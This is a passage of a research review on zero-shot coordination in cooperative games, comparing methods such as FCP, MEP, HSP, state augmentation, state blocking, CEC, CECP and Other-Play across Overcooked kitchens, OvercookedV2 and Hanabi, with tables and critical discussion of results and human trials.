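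Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the partner halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without fixed share kept playing as if it still had the old partner, and its reward dropped in the second half. They also argue that with a completely new kind of partner, TALENTS does no worse than the best response to the most similar type it knows. But the weights measure only how well each type predicts the partner's actions, and the best response to the type that predicts best may not get the highest reward.

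The kitchens were harder than the classic ones, with two recipes, three cooking stations, orders that expire and dishes that can burn. The test partners were 12 new agents that preferred particular behaviours. The table compares TALENTS with GAMMA and with a single best response to the training population.

| Agent | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
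| TALENTS | 461 | 688 | 28 | 547 | 431 |
| GAMMA | 418 | 377 | 41 | 454 | 323 |
| Single best response | 387 | 232 | 70 | 90 | 195 |

TALENTS won clearly in three kitchens but came last in Forced Coordination. Li and colleagues suggest that strict division of work is rewarded in this kitchen, while TALENTS prepares agents for a wide range of partners, including uncooperative ones. The test partners were made the same way as one of the three training populations, so they may have been easier to recognise than a person would be.

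Li and colleagues therefore also tested the agents with 119 people recruited online. Each person was assigned one of three kitchens (Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination) and played a four-minute round there with each of the three agents. The researchers slowed the agents to the speed of an average human player, so that none could gain an advantage by moving faster. After each round, participants rated their workload, their satisfaction, their trust in the agent, and how fluent and well coordinated the teamwork was.

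Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. People also rated TALENTS as more fluent to work with and more trustworthy than the single best response, but the paper reports no significant advantage over GAMMA in these ratings. Li and colleagues excluded inactive participants and people who failed attention checks. Their reported statistics suggest that the analysis included scores from about 85 people and ratings from a little over 60. The trial is good evidence that TALENTS helps people score in these kitchens, but weaker evidence that they notice how it adapts.

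*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a similar method that infers the partner's strategy and chooses a suitable agent from a pool to play with it. The method matched or beat a single best-response agent in almost all of the seven Overcooked kitchens tested.

### Seven methods with the same test partners

FCP, MEP, HSP, COLE and E3T each came first in the study that introduced it. Wang and colleagues compared all five, along with TrajeDi and self-play, using the test partners of ZSC-Eval. They ranked the methods by best-response proximity in each of nine kitchens at three population sizes, giving 27 rankings.

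| Method | Times ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 13 | 2.0 |
| MEP | 8 | 2.4 |
| FCP | 1 | 3.9 |
| TrajeDi | 2 | 3.9 |
| COLE | 2 | 4.6 |
| E3T | 1 | 4.6 |
| Self-play | 0 | 6.5 |

Self-play came last in 22 of the 27 rankings, so any other method is usually an improvement. The order of the other methods is less certain. HSP probably benefits because its practice partners resemble the test partners. MEP doesn't have this advantage, so its second place is more impressive.

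The table compares ways of choosing practice partners better than it compares complete agents. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version of COLE, without the Shapley value, to save time. They also left out E3T's network for predicting the partner's actions, to compare training partners fairly, and set ε to 0.5. E3T's low rank therefore does not refute the results of Yan and colleagues.

Larger populations usually helped, but the gain was clear only in kitchens with several recipes, where partners can differ in more ways. For FCP and COLE, increasing the population from the middle size to the largest did not help. Wang and colleagues say this is because neither method has a mechanism for making new partners different from the old ones.

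The methods fell further short of the best response with expert partners than with moderate ones, and larger populations also helped less. Wang and colleagues think that the training populations contain too few different experts. In FCP, for example, two thirds of the practice partners are untrained or half-trained, and the fully trained ones may share most of their habits. Practicing with them prepares an agent for mistakes but not for a skilled cook who divides the work in an unfamiliar way. Part of the difference may also come from the partners' skill, because a good agent can do most of the cooking alone when its partner is weak.

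### Newer agents

In the five classic kitchens, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) paired agents with partners trained by other methods. Agents from most earlier methods scored much lower with these partners than with partners trained separately by the same method. Agents trained with the paper's own method still scored well.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) extends the prediction of partners' intentions to kitchens that the agent can only partly see. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), AI systems that write software create the agent's policy by turning a written description of a convention into a program that follows it.

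Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest sign that the older methods are out of date. They trained FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and a newer method, PACE, separately for each of the five classic kitchens. An agent that had practised with varied partners in thousands of other kitchens, but never in these five, beat all four on average, both in cross-play and with human proxies. Carroll and colleagues had suggested such an experiment in 2019 because they thought an agent able to cook anywhere might have to learn more general ways of working together.

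## Does the cooking game really test coordination?

*OvercookedV2* argues that when an agent scores poorly with a new partner in the original kitchens, the usual reason is that the partner brings about situations the agent never met in training and does not know how to handle. Researchers often treat such scores as failures to coordinate, but the paper concludes that the original game is not a suitable benchmark for zero-shot coordination. It introduces a new version in which players have to communicate.

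### Two ways to fail with a stranger

Two people walking toward each other in a corridor will collide if one always keeps left and the other always keeps right, however skilled they are, because their conventions clash. In the paper's *button game*, partners can fail even when their conventions don't clash.

Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs. Button 0 lights bulb 0 for a cat and bulb 1 for a dog, button 1 lights bulb 2 for a cat and bulb 3 for a dog, and so on. Bob sees which bulb lights up but not the animal, and guesses whether it was a cat or a dog. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

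An even-numbered bulb always means a cat and an odd-numbered bulb always means a dog, so Alice and Bob don't need to agree on a code. Agents trained in self-play still failed with partners from other training runs. An Alice who always presses button 0 only lights bulbs 0 and 1 for her Bob. If a new Alice presses button 3, bulb 6 or 7 lights up, and that Bob hasn't learned how to respond. A Bob who practised with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

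The researchers saw similar behaviour when they played Overcooked with the agents from Carroll and colleagues' study. In Cramped Room, putting plates on several counters was enough to stop the agents' progress. They stood in a corner or repeatedly put down and picked up an onion, although they could still have taken every step needed for the next soup.

In theory, too, real clashes should be rare. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so each can in principle work out a good plan for the pair from the current situation, whatever happened earlier. The two plans will work together unless they conflict immediately, as when the cooks meet head-on in an aisle.

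### Starting from other pairs' games

To measure how much unfamiliar situations matter, the researchers trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and another ten with a change they call *state augmentation*:

1. Every pairing of the ten agents plays some games, and a program saves every tenth situation.
2. Each agent trains with copies of itself, but its games start from randomly chosen saved situations.
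3. These two steps repeat ten times in the course of training.

The agents never practise with one another, so they cannot agree on conventions that way. Both groups train for the same number of steps. The table gives average returns in self-play and cross-play.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
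| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |

The first two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. In the other three, some pairs of ordinary agents delivered hardly any soup, while no pair of augmented agents failed completely. Since the augmented agents had encountered new situations but no new partners, this is good evidence that unfamiliar situations cause many of the worst failures.

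State augmentation nearly closes the gap in Forced Coordination, but 42% of the gap remains in Counter Circuit and 60% in Coordination Ring. The paper therefore overstates the result when it says that the gap nearly closes in all the kitchens.

The gap between self-play and cross-play scores understates the improvement in Coordination Ring. Cross-play scores doubled, but self-play scores also rose because some agents found a faster routine that scores about 300 points. When one of these agents is paired with a slower one, they may score less than 300 even without any misunderstanding, so part of the remaining gap may reflect differences in skill.

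Clashing conventions probably explain some of the rest. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, cooks must agree on a direction of travel, and the paper attributes the original gap there to two equally good strategies that lead agents into unfamiliar situations. Clashing conventions and unfamiliar situations are hard to separate as causes, because a cook that walks the other way follows a different convention and also creates situations its partner has never seen.

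The experiment also tested the ten agents only with each other, so it does not show how they would do with partners from outside the group. The saved situations used in training came from games between these same agents, so they had already seen the kinds of situation their future partners create. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, but separate laboratories could not train this way without exchanging agents.

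Separate training runs may arrive at the same habit, so a small gap doesn't prove that a kitchen has only one convention, either. The gap in Cramped Room is just 2 points, yet a self-play agent failed there when paired with Lauffer and colleagues' anticlockwise cook.

How much conventions matter also depends on the version of the game. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses a variant in which players choose whole tasks, such as "get tomato" or "chop", instead of single steps. Many joint plans earn similar returns in this variant, and the paper reports that success depends on both conventions and what each partner can do.

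*OvercookedV2* mainly criticizes the original game as a test of zero-shot coordination in the strict sense. It accepts that the game is a hard test of ad hoc teamwork, where partners differ more in skill and strategy. The distinction hardly matters to someone who has to cook with the agent, because an agent that freezes when a plate is in an odd place is a poor teammate even if no convention is involved.

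### Partners that avoid certain situations

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* gives agents unfamiliar situations in another way, by changing the routes their practice partners take. The program picks a situation from earlier games and penalises the partner for coming close to it. If that situation involves standing in a particular aisle, the partner learns to make soup by another route. The partner's reward at each step is

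r − α · Σ 1 / (d + ε),

where r is the ordinary reward, d is the distance between the new situation and a blocked one, and the sum runs over all the blocked situations. α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The agent practises partly with copies of itself and partly with such partners. It receives the ordinary reward and does not know what is blocked.

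A partner that avoids essential situations, such as picking up a plate, is useless. The program therefore estimates ΔV, the return that a pair loses when a situation is blocked, and chooses which situations to block with probability proportional to exp(−β · ΔV). At first β is 0, so all situations are equally likely to be blocked. As β rises to 1, the program blocks essential situations less and less often.

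In the original Coordination Ring, agents trained with state blocking scored 333 with their own copies and 316 with separately trained agents. Ordinary self-play agents in the same study scored 287 and 41. In Counter Circuit, state blocking raised the score with separately trained agents from 32 to 168, but this was still 78 points below the score with copies. The study tuned state blocking separately for each environment but used the official implementations of earlier methods, which may exaggerate its lead.

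An experiment in Counter Circuit shows that the kind of unfamiliar situation used in training matters. When training left out the blocked partners but kept the partner's random actions, the cross-play score fell to 38, the same as E3T, which relies on random actions. Random moves rarely form a sensible alternative route, which is what a different cook is likely to take.

The paper also tests a game in which conventions clearly do clash. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid and earn the most when each reaches a different one of four goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 in cross-play, while agents trained with state blocking scored 957 in cross-play. All positions are visible, so these agents can presumably see where the others are heading and take the remaining goal. Practice with varied partners can therefore resolve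 real clashes too, so good cross-play scores after such practice do not prove that a game has no clashing conventions.

In the original kitchens, 40 people also played 60-second rounds with agents from several methods. The agents trained with state blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, had the fewest collisions per delivery and received the best ratings for smooth teamwork.

The same study casts doubt on the size of the original gap. Its ordinary self-play agents lost 66 points in Cramped Room and 190 in Forced Coordination, compared with 2 and 61 in *OvercookedV2*. The game code, network design and training settings evidently greatly affect the gap, so a kitchen that looks easy in one study may not be in another.

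### A recipe that only one cook can see

The new version of the game makes communication necessary by hiding information. In the tests, each cook sees only two cells in every direction. A cook could still walk over and look, so some kitchens also put the recipe where only one cook can see it. The game picks a new recipe at random after every correct delivery.

The cooks also start in random places. If every game began the same way and nothing happened by chance, two agents could memorise a list of moves and ignore what they saw.

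A correct soup earns 20 points, and in these tests a wrong one loses 20. Without the penalty, a cook with access to everything could score points by ignoring its partner and alternating between the two possible soups, but the penalty reduces that strategy's average score to zero.

There are three kinds of kitchen, each in a simpler and a harder form:

- **Grounded Coordination.** One cook sees the recipe and the other prepares the soup. The informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to its partner, at a cost of 5 points. The button is a *grounded* signal, which means that its content is true whatever the players have agreed. Self-play agents avoid the cost by inventing a free code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, but strangers do not know the code.
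- **Test-Time Protocol Formation.** There is no button, but the cooks receive a signal when a delivery is correct. Suppose the informed cook steps left and its partner guesses that this means onion soup. If the delivery succeeds, both can keep that meaning, and if it fails, they can try the opposite one. A fixed policy cannot work with every stranger here, so agents have to settle on a code during the game.
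- **Demo Cook.** There is neither a button nor a delivery signal. The informed cook shows the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot, and the other has to understand this.

The researchers tested self-play, state augmentation, Fictitious Co-Play and Other-Play, which here randomly swaps the two ingredients in each player's view during training. The table gives the average return in self-play, then in cross-play.

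| Kitchen | Self-play training | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
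| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

A negative average means teams lost more points than they earned. The recipe changes only after a correct delivery, so a cook that misreads its partner's code can serve the same wrong soup repeatedly. Recordings of the games show this, as well as cooks that stop moving altogether.

State augmentation helped a lot in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, but cross-play scores stayed low elsewhere. The paper takes this as proof that experience of more situations is not enough in the new game. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents now have a memory and respond to everything they have seen since the game began. State augmentation starts an agent in the middle of another pair's game, so the agent sees an unfamiliar scene without the unfamiliar history that led to it. The Test-Time kitchens are better evidence, since cooks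 there must discover what a signal means while they play.

The test is also hard on Fictitious Co-Play, which used a population of only eight self-play agents. Its agents scored poorly even when paired with copies of themselves, and the paper acknowledges that a larger population could help.

### What agents see

Some failures in the new game also have little to do with communication. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) returned to the simple Demo Cook kitchen and changed how agents receive their view. The original program placed each cook's view on a map of the whole kitchen and filled the rest with zeros. The researchers instead gave the agent only the visible area, centred on the agent.

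With this change, Other-Play averaged 117 in cross-play, up from the 47 first reported, and ordinary self-play averaged 104. Benintendi and colleagues explain that the old format let agents build conventions around fixed places in the kitchen, and swapping the ingredients did not prevent this. The two studies differ in other ways, so the change of view may not account for the whole improvement.

Benintendi and colleagues' own method, MATE, raised the cross-play score to 132. It gives each agent a map of where its partner's network is attending, much as people follow each other's gaze, and trains the agent to focus on the objects its partner will attend to next. MATE did better than Other-Play even though the two cooks' views overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 steps. But it needs a partner whose attention the agent can read, and they tested it only with other AI agents.

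### Agents that should learn during the game

The Test-Time kitchens seem well suited to *in-context reinforcement learning*, in which a trained network improves by reading the record of its own recent games, without changing its weights. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tried two such methods in the new game. Algorithm Distillation learns from records of agents improving from random to skilled play. Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict what a skilled agent would do next.

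Both agents learned from about 150 million recorded steps with 80 trained partners. Their test partners were hand-written cooks from four families, ranging from those that did almost nothing alone to those that could make soup unaided. Each agent played 100 short games with each partner, and the partner never changed its strategy.

Across the six kitchens, Algorithm Distillation averaged 8.1 points, while Decision-Pretrained Transformer and a cook that acted at random both averaged 7.4. The trained agents' scores stayed flat from the first game to the last, so they evidently had not learned to work with their partners.

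The averages need careful interpretation. In four of the kitchens, teams with a partner from the most capable family earned 35 to 40 points when the other cook acted at random, so the partner did nearly all the work. In the wide Test-Time kitchen, the random cook got 0 while the trained agents averaged −8 and −16, but a cook that never serves anything avoids the penalty for serving a wrong soup. The returns are also not divided by those of a best response, so a zero with the least capable partners may partly reflect those partners' limited ability.

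The flat scores are harder to dismiss. The researchers tried longer records, larger networks, a different type of memory and a training method that directly maximises the return. They also told the agents what their partners had done at each step. None of these changes made the agents improve reliably during play. In two unfamiliar kitchens, the random cook did better on average than either trained agent.

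### Programs written by language models

In late 2026, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* showed that general-purpose AI models could already handle the new game's hardest kitchens, which its developers had expected to require fundamentally new methods. The researchers gave a language model the game's rules and up to two hours to write, test and revise a program that would control a cook without the model's involvement during games. They told the model to prepare for independently written partners, but it could test its program only in self-play.

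The table compares programs from two of the models against the best cross-play score of any earlier method in the paper's comparison. That comparison also included MEP and GAMMA.

| Kitchen | Best earlier method: cross-play | GPT-6 Astra: self-play / cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
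| Test-time, simple | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |

The programs signal which convention they will use, detect when a partner departs from it, and switch to another convention. Weaker models did much worse. For example, programs from GPT-5.6 Luna had average cross-play scores of only 8 and 4 in the two Test-Time kitchens.

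The results depended on the instructions as well as the model's ability. When the researchers asked only for the highest self-play score, the stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores, because they were better at inventing private codes.

Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results, although the models might have read about the game in their training data. The Claude models that the researchers questioned could name all six kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any, and no model could draw one exactly. Programs for two newly designed kitchens also worked well together. Those from Astra and Fable averaged 64 to 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play agents.

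Programs written by the same model may also have a subtler advantage, since they may share its ideas about what a signal naturally means. The researchers worded the instructions differently for each run, and programs from different companies' models also worked together better than agents from the best earlier method did with each other. But all these models learned from largely similar human writing, which may give them a common background. People have one too, so this isn't necessarily a mark against the programs, but it makes their partners less unfamiliar than they seem.

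In the new game, the programs' partners were other programs written to cooperate with strangers, so both sides could adapt. The hand-written cooks that defeated the in-context learners never adapted. The study did not pair its Overcooked programs with partners like these or with people.

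## Can an agent handle a new partner in a new kitchen?

Researchers tested most of the agents described so far in the kitchens where the agents had trained, so only the partner was new. A household robot would have to cope with an unfamiliar person and an unfamiliar kitchen at once.

Suppose one agent has learned to walk three squares left from the onion dispenser and interact, while another has learned to look for the pot. In the training kitchen, both agents put the onion in the pot and score equally well, so no test there can distinguish them. If the pot is moved by one square, only the second agent still makes soup. A test on the training layout therefore hides overfitting to the map, just as a self-play score hides overfitting to the partner.

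In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) trained an agent in a single kitchen and tested it in all five classic ones. Its returns dropped steeply in the kitchens it hadn't trained in.

### The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge

The benchmark lets agents train in any number of generated kitchens but withholds the test kitchens. The generator starts with an empty grid and adds two cooks, up to 15 walls, and one or two each of onion dispensers, dish dispensers, pots and serving counters. It does not check whether the cooks can make soup, and in about a quarter of the random kitchens they cannot.

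The training method has to cope with this by choosing which kitchens the agent practises in. Ruhdorfer and colleagues compared four such *curricula*:

- **Domain randomisation** uses a new random kitchen each time.
- **Prioritised Level Replay (PLR)** returns to random kitchens where the agent seems to have most left to learn.
- **ACCEL** also makes small changes to such kitchens, such as moving a pot.
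- **PAIRED** trains a second network to build the kitchens. Two agents practise in each one, and the builder earns more when one does much better than the other. An impossible kitchen earns it nothing, because both agents score zero.

After about 400 million steps of self-play, the agents played with copies of themselves in the five classic kitchens. The PAIRED agents averaged 13 points, which is less than one soup per game. Those trained with domain randomisation averaged 4, and the other two groups averaged less than 1. A reference agent trained in these five kitchens averaged 217.

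The benchmark also has 32 kitchens made by mirroring, rotating and squeezing simple rooms. Returns varied widely even between mirrored and rotated versions of the same room, although the same strategy works in all of them.

For the partner test, Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained two populations of 24 agents in each classic kitchen, one with Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) and one with Maximum Entropy Population-based training. The table gives average returns with the FCP partners. The last column shows the reference agent paired with a copy of itself.

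| Kitchen | Random cook | PAIRED agent | Reference agent | Reference agent, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 7 | 46 | 126 | 242 |
| Cramped Room | 66 | 72 | 121 | 202 |
| Coordination Ring | 20 | 24 | 60 | 293 |
| Counter Circuit | 9 | 12 | 23 | 142 |
| Forced Coordination | 2 | 2 | 22 | 205 |

Asymmetric Advantages, where a cook can work alone, was the only kitchen in which the PAIRED agent clearly beat a cook that acted at random. In Cramped Room, it scored 72 points and the random cook scored 66, so the partners must have done nearly all the work.

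The reference agent had trained in all five kitchens but still lost most of its return when the partner changed. Part of that loss is unavoidable because two thirds of the partners are half-trained or worse, and the benchmark does not correct for this by dividing the agent's return by that of a best response to each partner. Even so, training in five kitchens evidently did not prepare the agent for new partners.

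Ruhdorfer and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the practice kitchens. The curricula drifted towards simple, open rooms, but the agents did worst in kitchens with narrow corridors or long distances between objects.

### Choosing kitchens by return or by regret

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) avoids impossible kitchens by using a path-finding program to check each of its 6,000 generated layouts. The agent practises with earlier versions of itself. For each of these partners, the training method keeps a list of the kitchens where the pair scored lowest, and it favours the lowest-scoring partners and kitchens.

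Earlier curricula for competitive games chose training environments by regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. You et al. compared this with choosing by the agent's return alone, testing agents with a human proxy in five unseen kitchens. Choosing by return gave better results in all five, both in their own method and in a version of Prioritized Level Replay (PLR). In a trial with 20 people, their agent scored highest in four of the five kitchens.

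They argue that regret does not suit cooperation because it ignores how well the players coordinate. The problem may instead be how they estimated regret. Calculating it requires the best possible return, which nobody knows in a new kitchen, so the program used the amount by which results exceeded the agent's own predictions. An agent that always fails in a kitchen soon predicts failure there, so the estimate falls to zero even though the agent still has plenty to learn. This would explain why the regret-based curriculum filled up with easy kitchens during training.

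Choosing kitchens by low return also depends on the path-finding check to rule out impossible ones. In the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, the same rule would pick the impossible kitchens because their return is always zero. You et al. acknowledge a milder version of this problem, in which the rule picks kitchens too hard for the agent to learn from.

### One partner, many kitchens

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results without a curriculum or varied partners. In Cross-environment Cooperation (CEC), an agent trains only with a copy of itself, but in a new random kitchen each game.

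The first test of the idea was a small game. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares, and they score while they stand on different ones. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both players, so there are two equally good ways to divide them, and self-play agents fail with unfamiliar partners as they do in the corridor. An FCP agent does better with unfamiliar partners but fails when the squares move. CEC agents trained with the players and squares in random places, never in the fixed arrangement. When paired in that arrangement with separately trained partners, they scored 0.931, while an ideal player would score 0.955.

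Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ Overcooked kitchens. It always puts at least one of each necessary object within reach, so every kitchen is solvable. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, more than seven times as many as in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge.

Separately trained CEC agents averaged 131 points when paired with each other in the five classic kitchens, none of which the generator had produced exactly. They outscored agents trained in those kitchens by self-play, FCP or E3T, the method whose practice partner acts partly at random. In 100 other unseen kitchens, the FCP and E3T agents scored zero. Extra practice in one classic kitchen raised a CEC agent's cross-play scores there but lowered them in the 100 new kitchens.

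Jha and colleagues explain that an agent trained in only one kitchen learns a sequence of movements, while an agent trained in many has to learn the task itself, which is to put onions in pots and take soup to the counter. The paths agents walked in Counter Circuit are consistent with this explanation. One self-play agent always circled clockwise and another anticlockwise, and the two did badly together. A CEC agent moved more evenly, spent most of its time near the pots, dispensers and serving counter, and could work with either self-play agent.

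The same records also fit a simpler explanation. An agent that has practised in millions of kitchens has met far more situations, and *OvercookedV2* found that unfamiliar situations cause many failures with new partners even when the kitchen stays the same. The two explanations are hard to separate, since an agent may simply learn the task when memorised routes don't help.

Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, half to play in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. With these players, CEC agents scored higher than FCP agents but lower than E3T agents, although FCP and E3T had trained in the test kitchen and CEC had not. People still rated CEC higher than E3T on average across seven questions, and they rated the version of CEC with extra practice in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T. CEC agents also collided with people least often.

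The researchers suggest that CEC agents give way and follow the person's lead, which lowers the score when the person's plan is inefficient. An agent could also have few collisions because it stands aside and does little, but people rated CEC the most adaptable partner, which makes this less likely.

### How new were the kitchens?

CEC's generator keeps only the walls of one of the five classic kitchens, then places the equipment and cooks at random. Half the time it also rotates the room 90 degrees. The test kitchens were therefore new arrangements of equipment in familiar rooms. This matters because the walls form the narrow aisles and dividing counters that make these kitchens hard for two cooks.

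Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained CEC agents and tested them in their 32 mirrored, rotated and squeezed kitchens, where the agents averaged 0.46 points. The PAIRED agents, which had trained with no knowledge of the test kitchens, averaged 20. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and the retrained agents may be worse than the originals. But a score this close to zero suggests that CEC agents learned to cook in only five kinds of kitchen.

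### Conventions that survive a change of kitchen

Changing the kitchen makes a rule such as "go to the third square from the left" useless, but a rule such as "walk clockwise" can still work in any ring-shaped kitchen as long as the partner does the same. An agent that trains only with a copy of itself can keep using such a rule no matter how many kitchens it trains in, because its partner follows the same rule.

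Jha and colleagues added two pink squares to their small game, so that players could score on either the green pair or the pink pair. This raised the number of conventions from two to four, and CEC's score in the fixed arrangement fell from 0.93 to 0.40. CEC still scored higher than FCP (0.25) and self-play (0.08).

Zhang and colleagues found such conventions directly by training eight agents with CEC and comparing their actions in the same situations. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. Across the classic kitchens, the eight agents' actions differed about as much as those of eight FCP partners trained in a single kitchen (0.30 against 0.31 on a measure where identical agents score 0). Such differences can be superficial, but agents going in opposite directions around a narrow ring usually get in each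 other's way.

In Zhang and colleagues' foraging test, two agents walk around a grid with two goals and earn a reward only when both stay on the same one. The test covered every combination of familiar and new partners with familiar and new goal positions. Self-play and FCP agents failed when the goal positions were new. CEC agents did well in new positions with a familiar partner, but when the partner was also new, they earned only about half as much as agents that had also practised with varied partners.

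### Varying partners and kitchens together

The agents that did better in the foraging test came from Zhang and colleagues' own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which has two stages. First, several agents train separately by CEC. These agents, along with checkpoints saved early, midway and late in training, become the training partners. The partners then stop learning, and a new agent practises with them in random kitchens.

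The new agent also learns to predict what will happen next. Its network condenses the game so far into a list of numbers, z, and uses z and the agent's own action a to predict the next state s′. Training maximises

expected return − λ · E[−log p(s′ | z, a)],

where λ sets the weight of the prediction error. The next state depends on what the partner does, so the network can predict it well only if z holds information about the partner. If the partner is about to put an onion in a pot, an accurate prediction has to include one more onion there.

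CECP's cross-play scores were clearly lower without this prediction. Zhang and colleagues could also tell from z whether a partner came from early, midway or late in training, and their accuracy grew as the game went on. The agent acts on this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot needs one more onion and a nearer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer pot, since the partner can bring the last one. With a beginner, it tends to walk to the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

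In 100 unseen kitchens, CECP agents scored higher in cross-play than CEC agents, while FCP and the other methods that train in a single kitchen failed. CECP also beat CEC on average in the five classic kitchens, and it did best in tests with 73 human players in two of them, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. These results have the same main weakness as CEC's, because both methods use the same generator and therefore the same walls. CECP also needs about seven times as much training as one CEC agent, because its six partners and the final agent each train for 3 billion steps. The comparison does not show how much CEC would gain from more training.

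Adding varied partners does not always help. When Jha and colleagues combined CEC with E3T's partly random partner, the cross-play score in the classic kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They thought random partners in changing kitchens made learning too noisy for the network and training time they used. CECP's partners are more consistent, and its prediction task gives the network another way to learn from them.

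*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) later found that random partners did help. It used a smaller version of the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, whose generator does not reuse the test kitchens' walls. The last method in the table chooses kitchens and partners jointly, favouring kitchen-partner pairs where returns vary most relative to their average, because the team sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

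| Training method | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random kitchens, self-play (CEC) | 41 | 20 | 13 |
| Random kitchens, random partners | 86 | 54 | 10 |
| Kitchens and partners chosen jointly | 97 | 60 | 17 |

The test partners were trained agents, planning programs and simple scripted cooks, some of which acted at random or stood still. Practice with partly random partners is good preparation for such a test. Jha and colleagues instead paired agents trained by the same method. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

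Varied kitchens can therefore replace varied partners when the practice kitchens resemble the test kitchens and their layout makes the best division of work clear. When several plans are equally good in every kitchen, as in the foraging game, an agent also needs practice with partners that choose different plans. Neither kind of variety is yet enough for every kitchen. In Forced Coordination, even agents trained on the jointly chosen curriculum delivered less than one soup per game.

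## How do agents fare with human-like partners in Hanabi?

A Hanabi player can't see its own cards, so it relies on hints, and a hint helps only if the receiver interprets it as the giver intended. In Overcooked, by contrast, a cook can watch its partner and often work out a sensible move from the state of the kitchen. The best average that Dizdarević and colleagues cite for Hanabi agents in self-play, where they play with copies of themselves, is 24.61 points out of 25, and some shuffles of the deck make 25 impossible. But agents that score almost as high in self-play can average less than 3 points with separately trained partners.

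### Private codes

Pairs that train together can use hints as a private code, like the pair that hinted "red" or "yellow" to mean "play your newest card". Each of the ten hints (five colours and five ranks) can stand for a complete instruction, which helps these pairs score so highly. The hints get their particular meanings by chance during training.

Hu and colleagues found that agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play method, use hints as codes that other agents can misread. One agent hinted the fifth colour to signal that its partner should discard the first card in the partner's hand. Another agent trained by the same method treated this hint as a signal to play its second card. Twelve SAD agents with different seeds and network designs averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other.

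### Shuffling the colours

Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed, removes codes that depend on particular colours. It makes use of a symmetry of the game, the fact that the colours are interchangeable:

1. Before each game, the program draws a random relabelling of the colours for each player separately.
2. Each player sees all the cards, stacks and hints in its own colours. A hint that one player gives as "red" may reach the other as "green", about cards that look green to that player.
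3. The players finish the game, and the network learns from the score as it would in self-play.

The agent therefore maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ, where φ(π) is its own policy with the colours swapped. The rule "red means play your second card" fails, because the receiver sees a different colour each time. A rule such as "if a hint points out one card, play it" still works, because relabelling doesn't change which card the hint points out.

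Other-Play raised the average score of separately trained SAD agents paired with each other from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed their self-play score. Hu and colleagues also tried an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is ready to play or safe to discard. This task alone raised the average to 17.65, and combining it with Other-Play raised it to 22.07.

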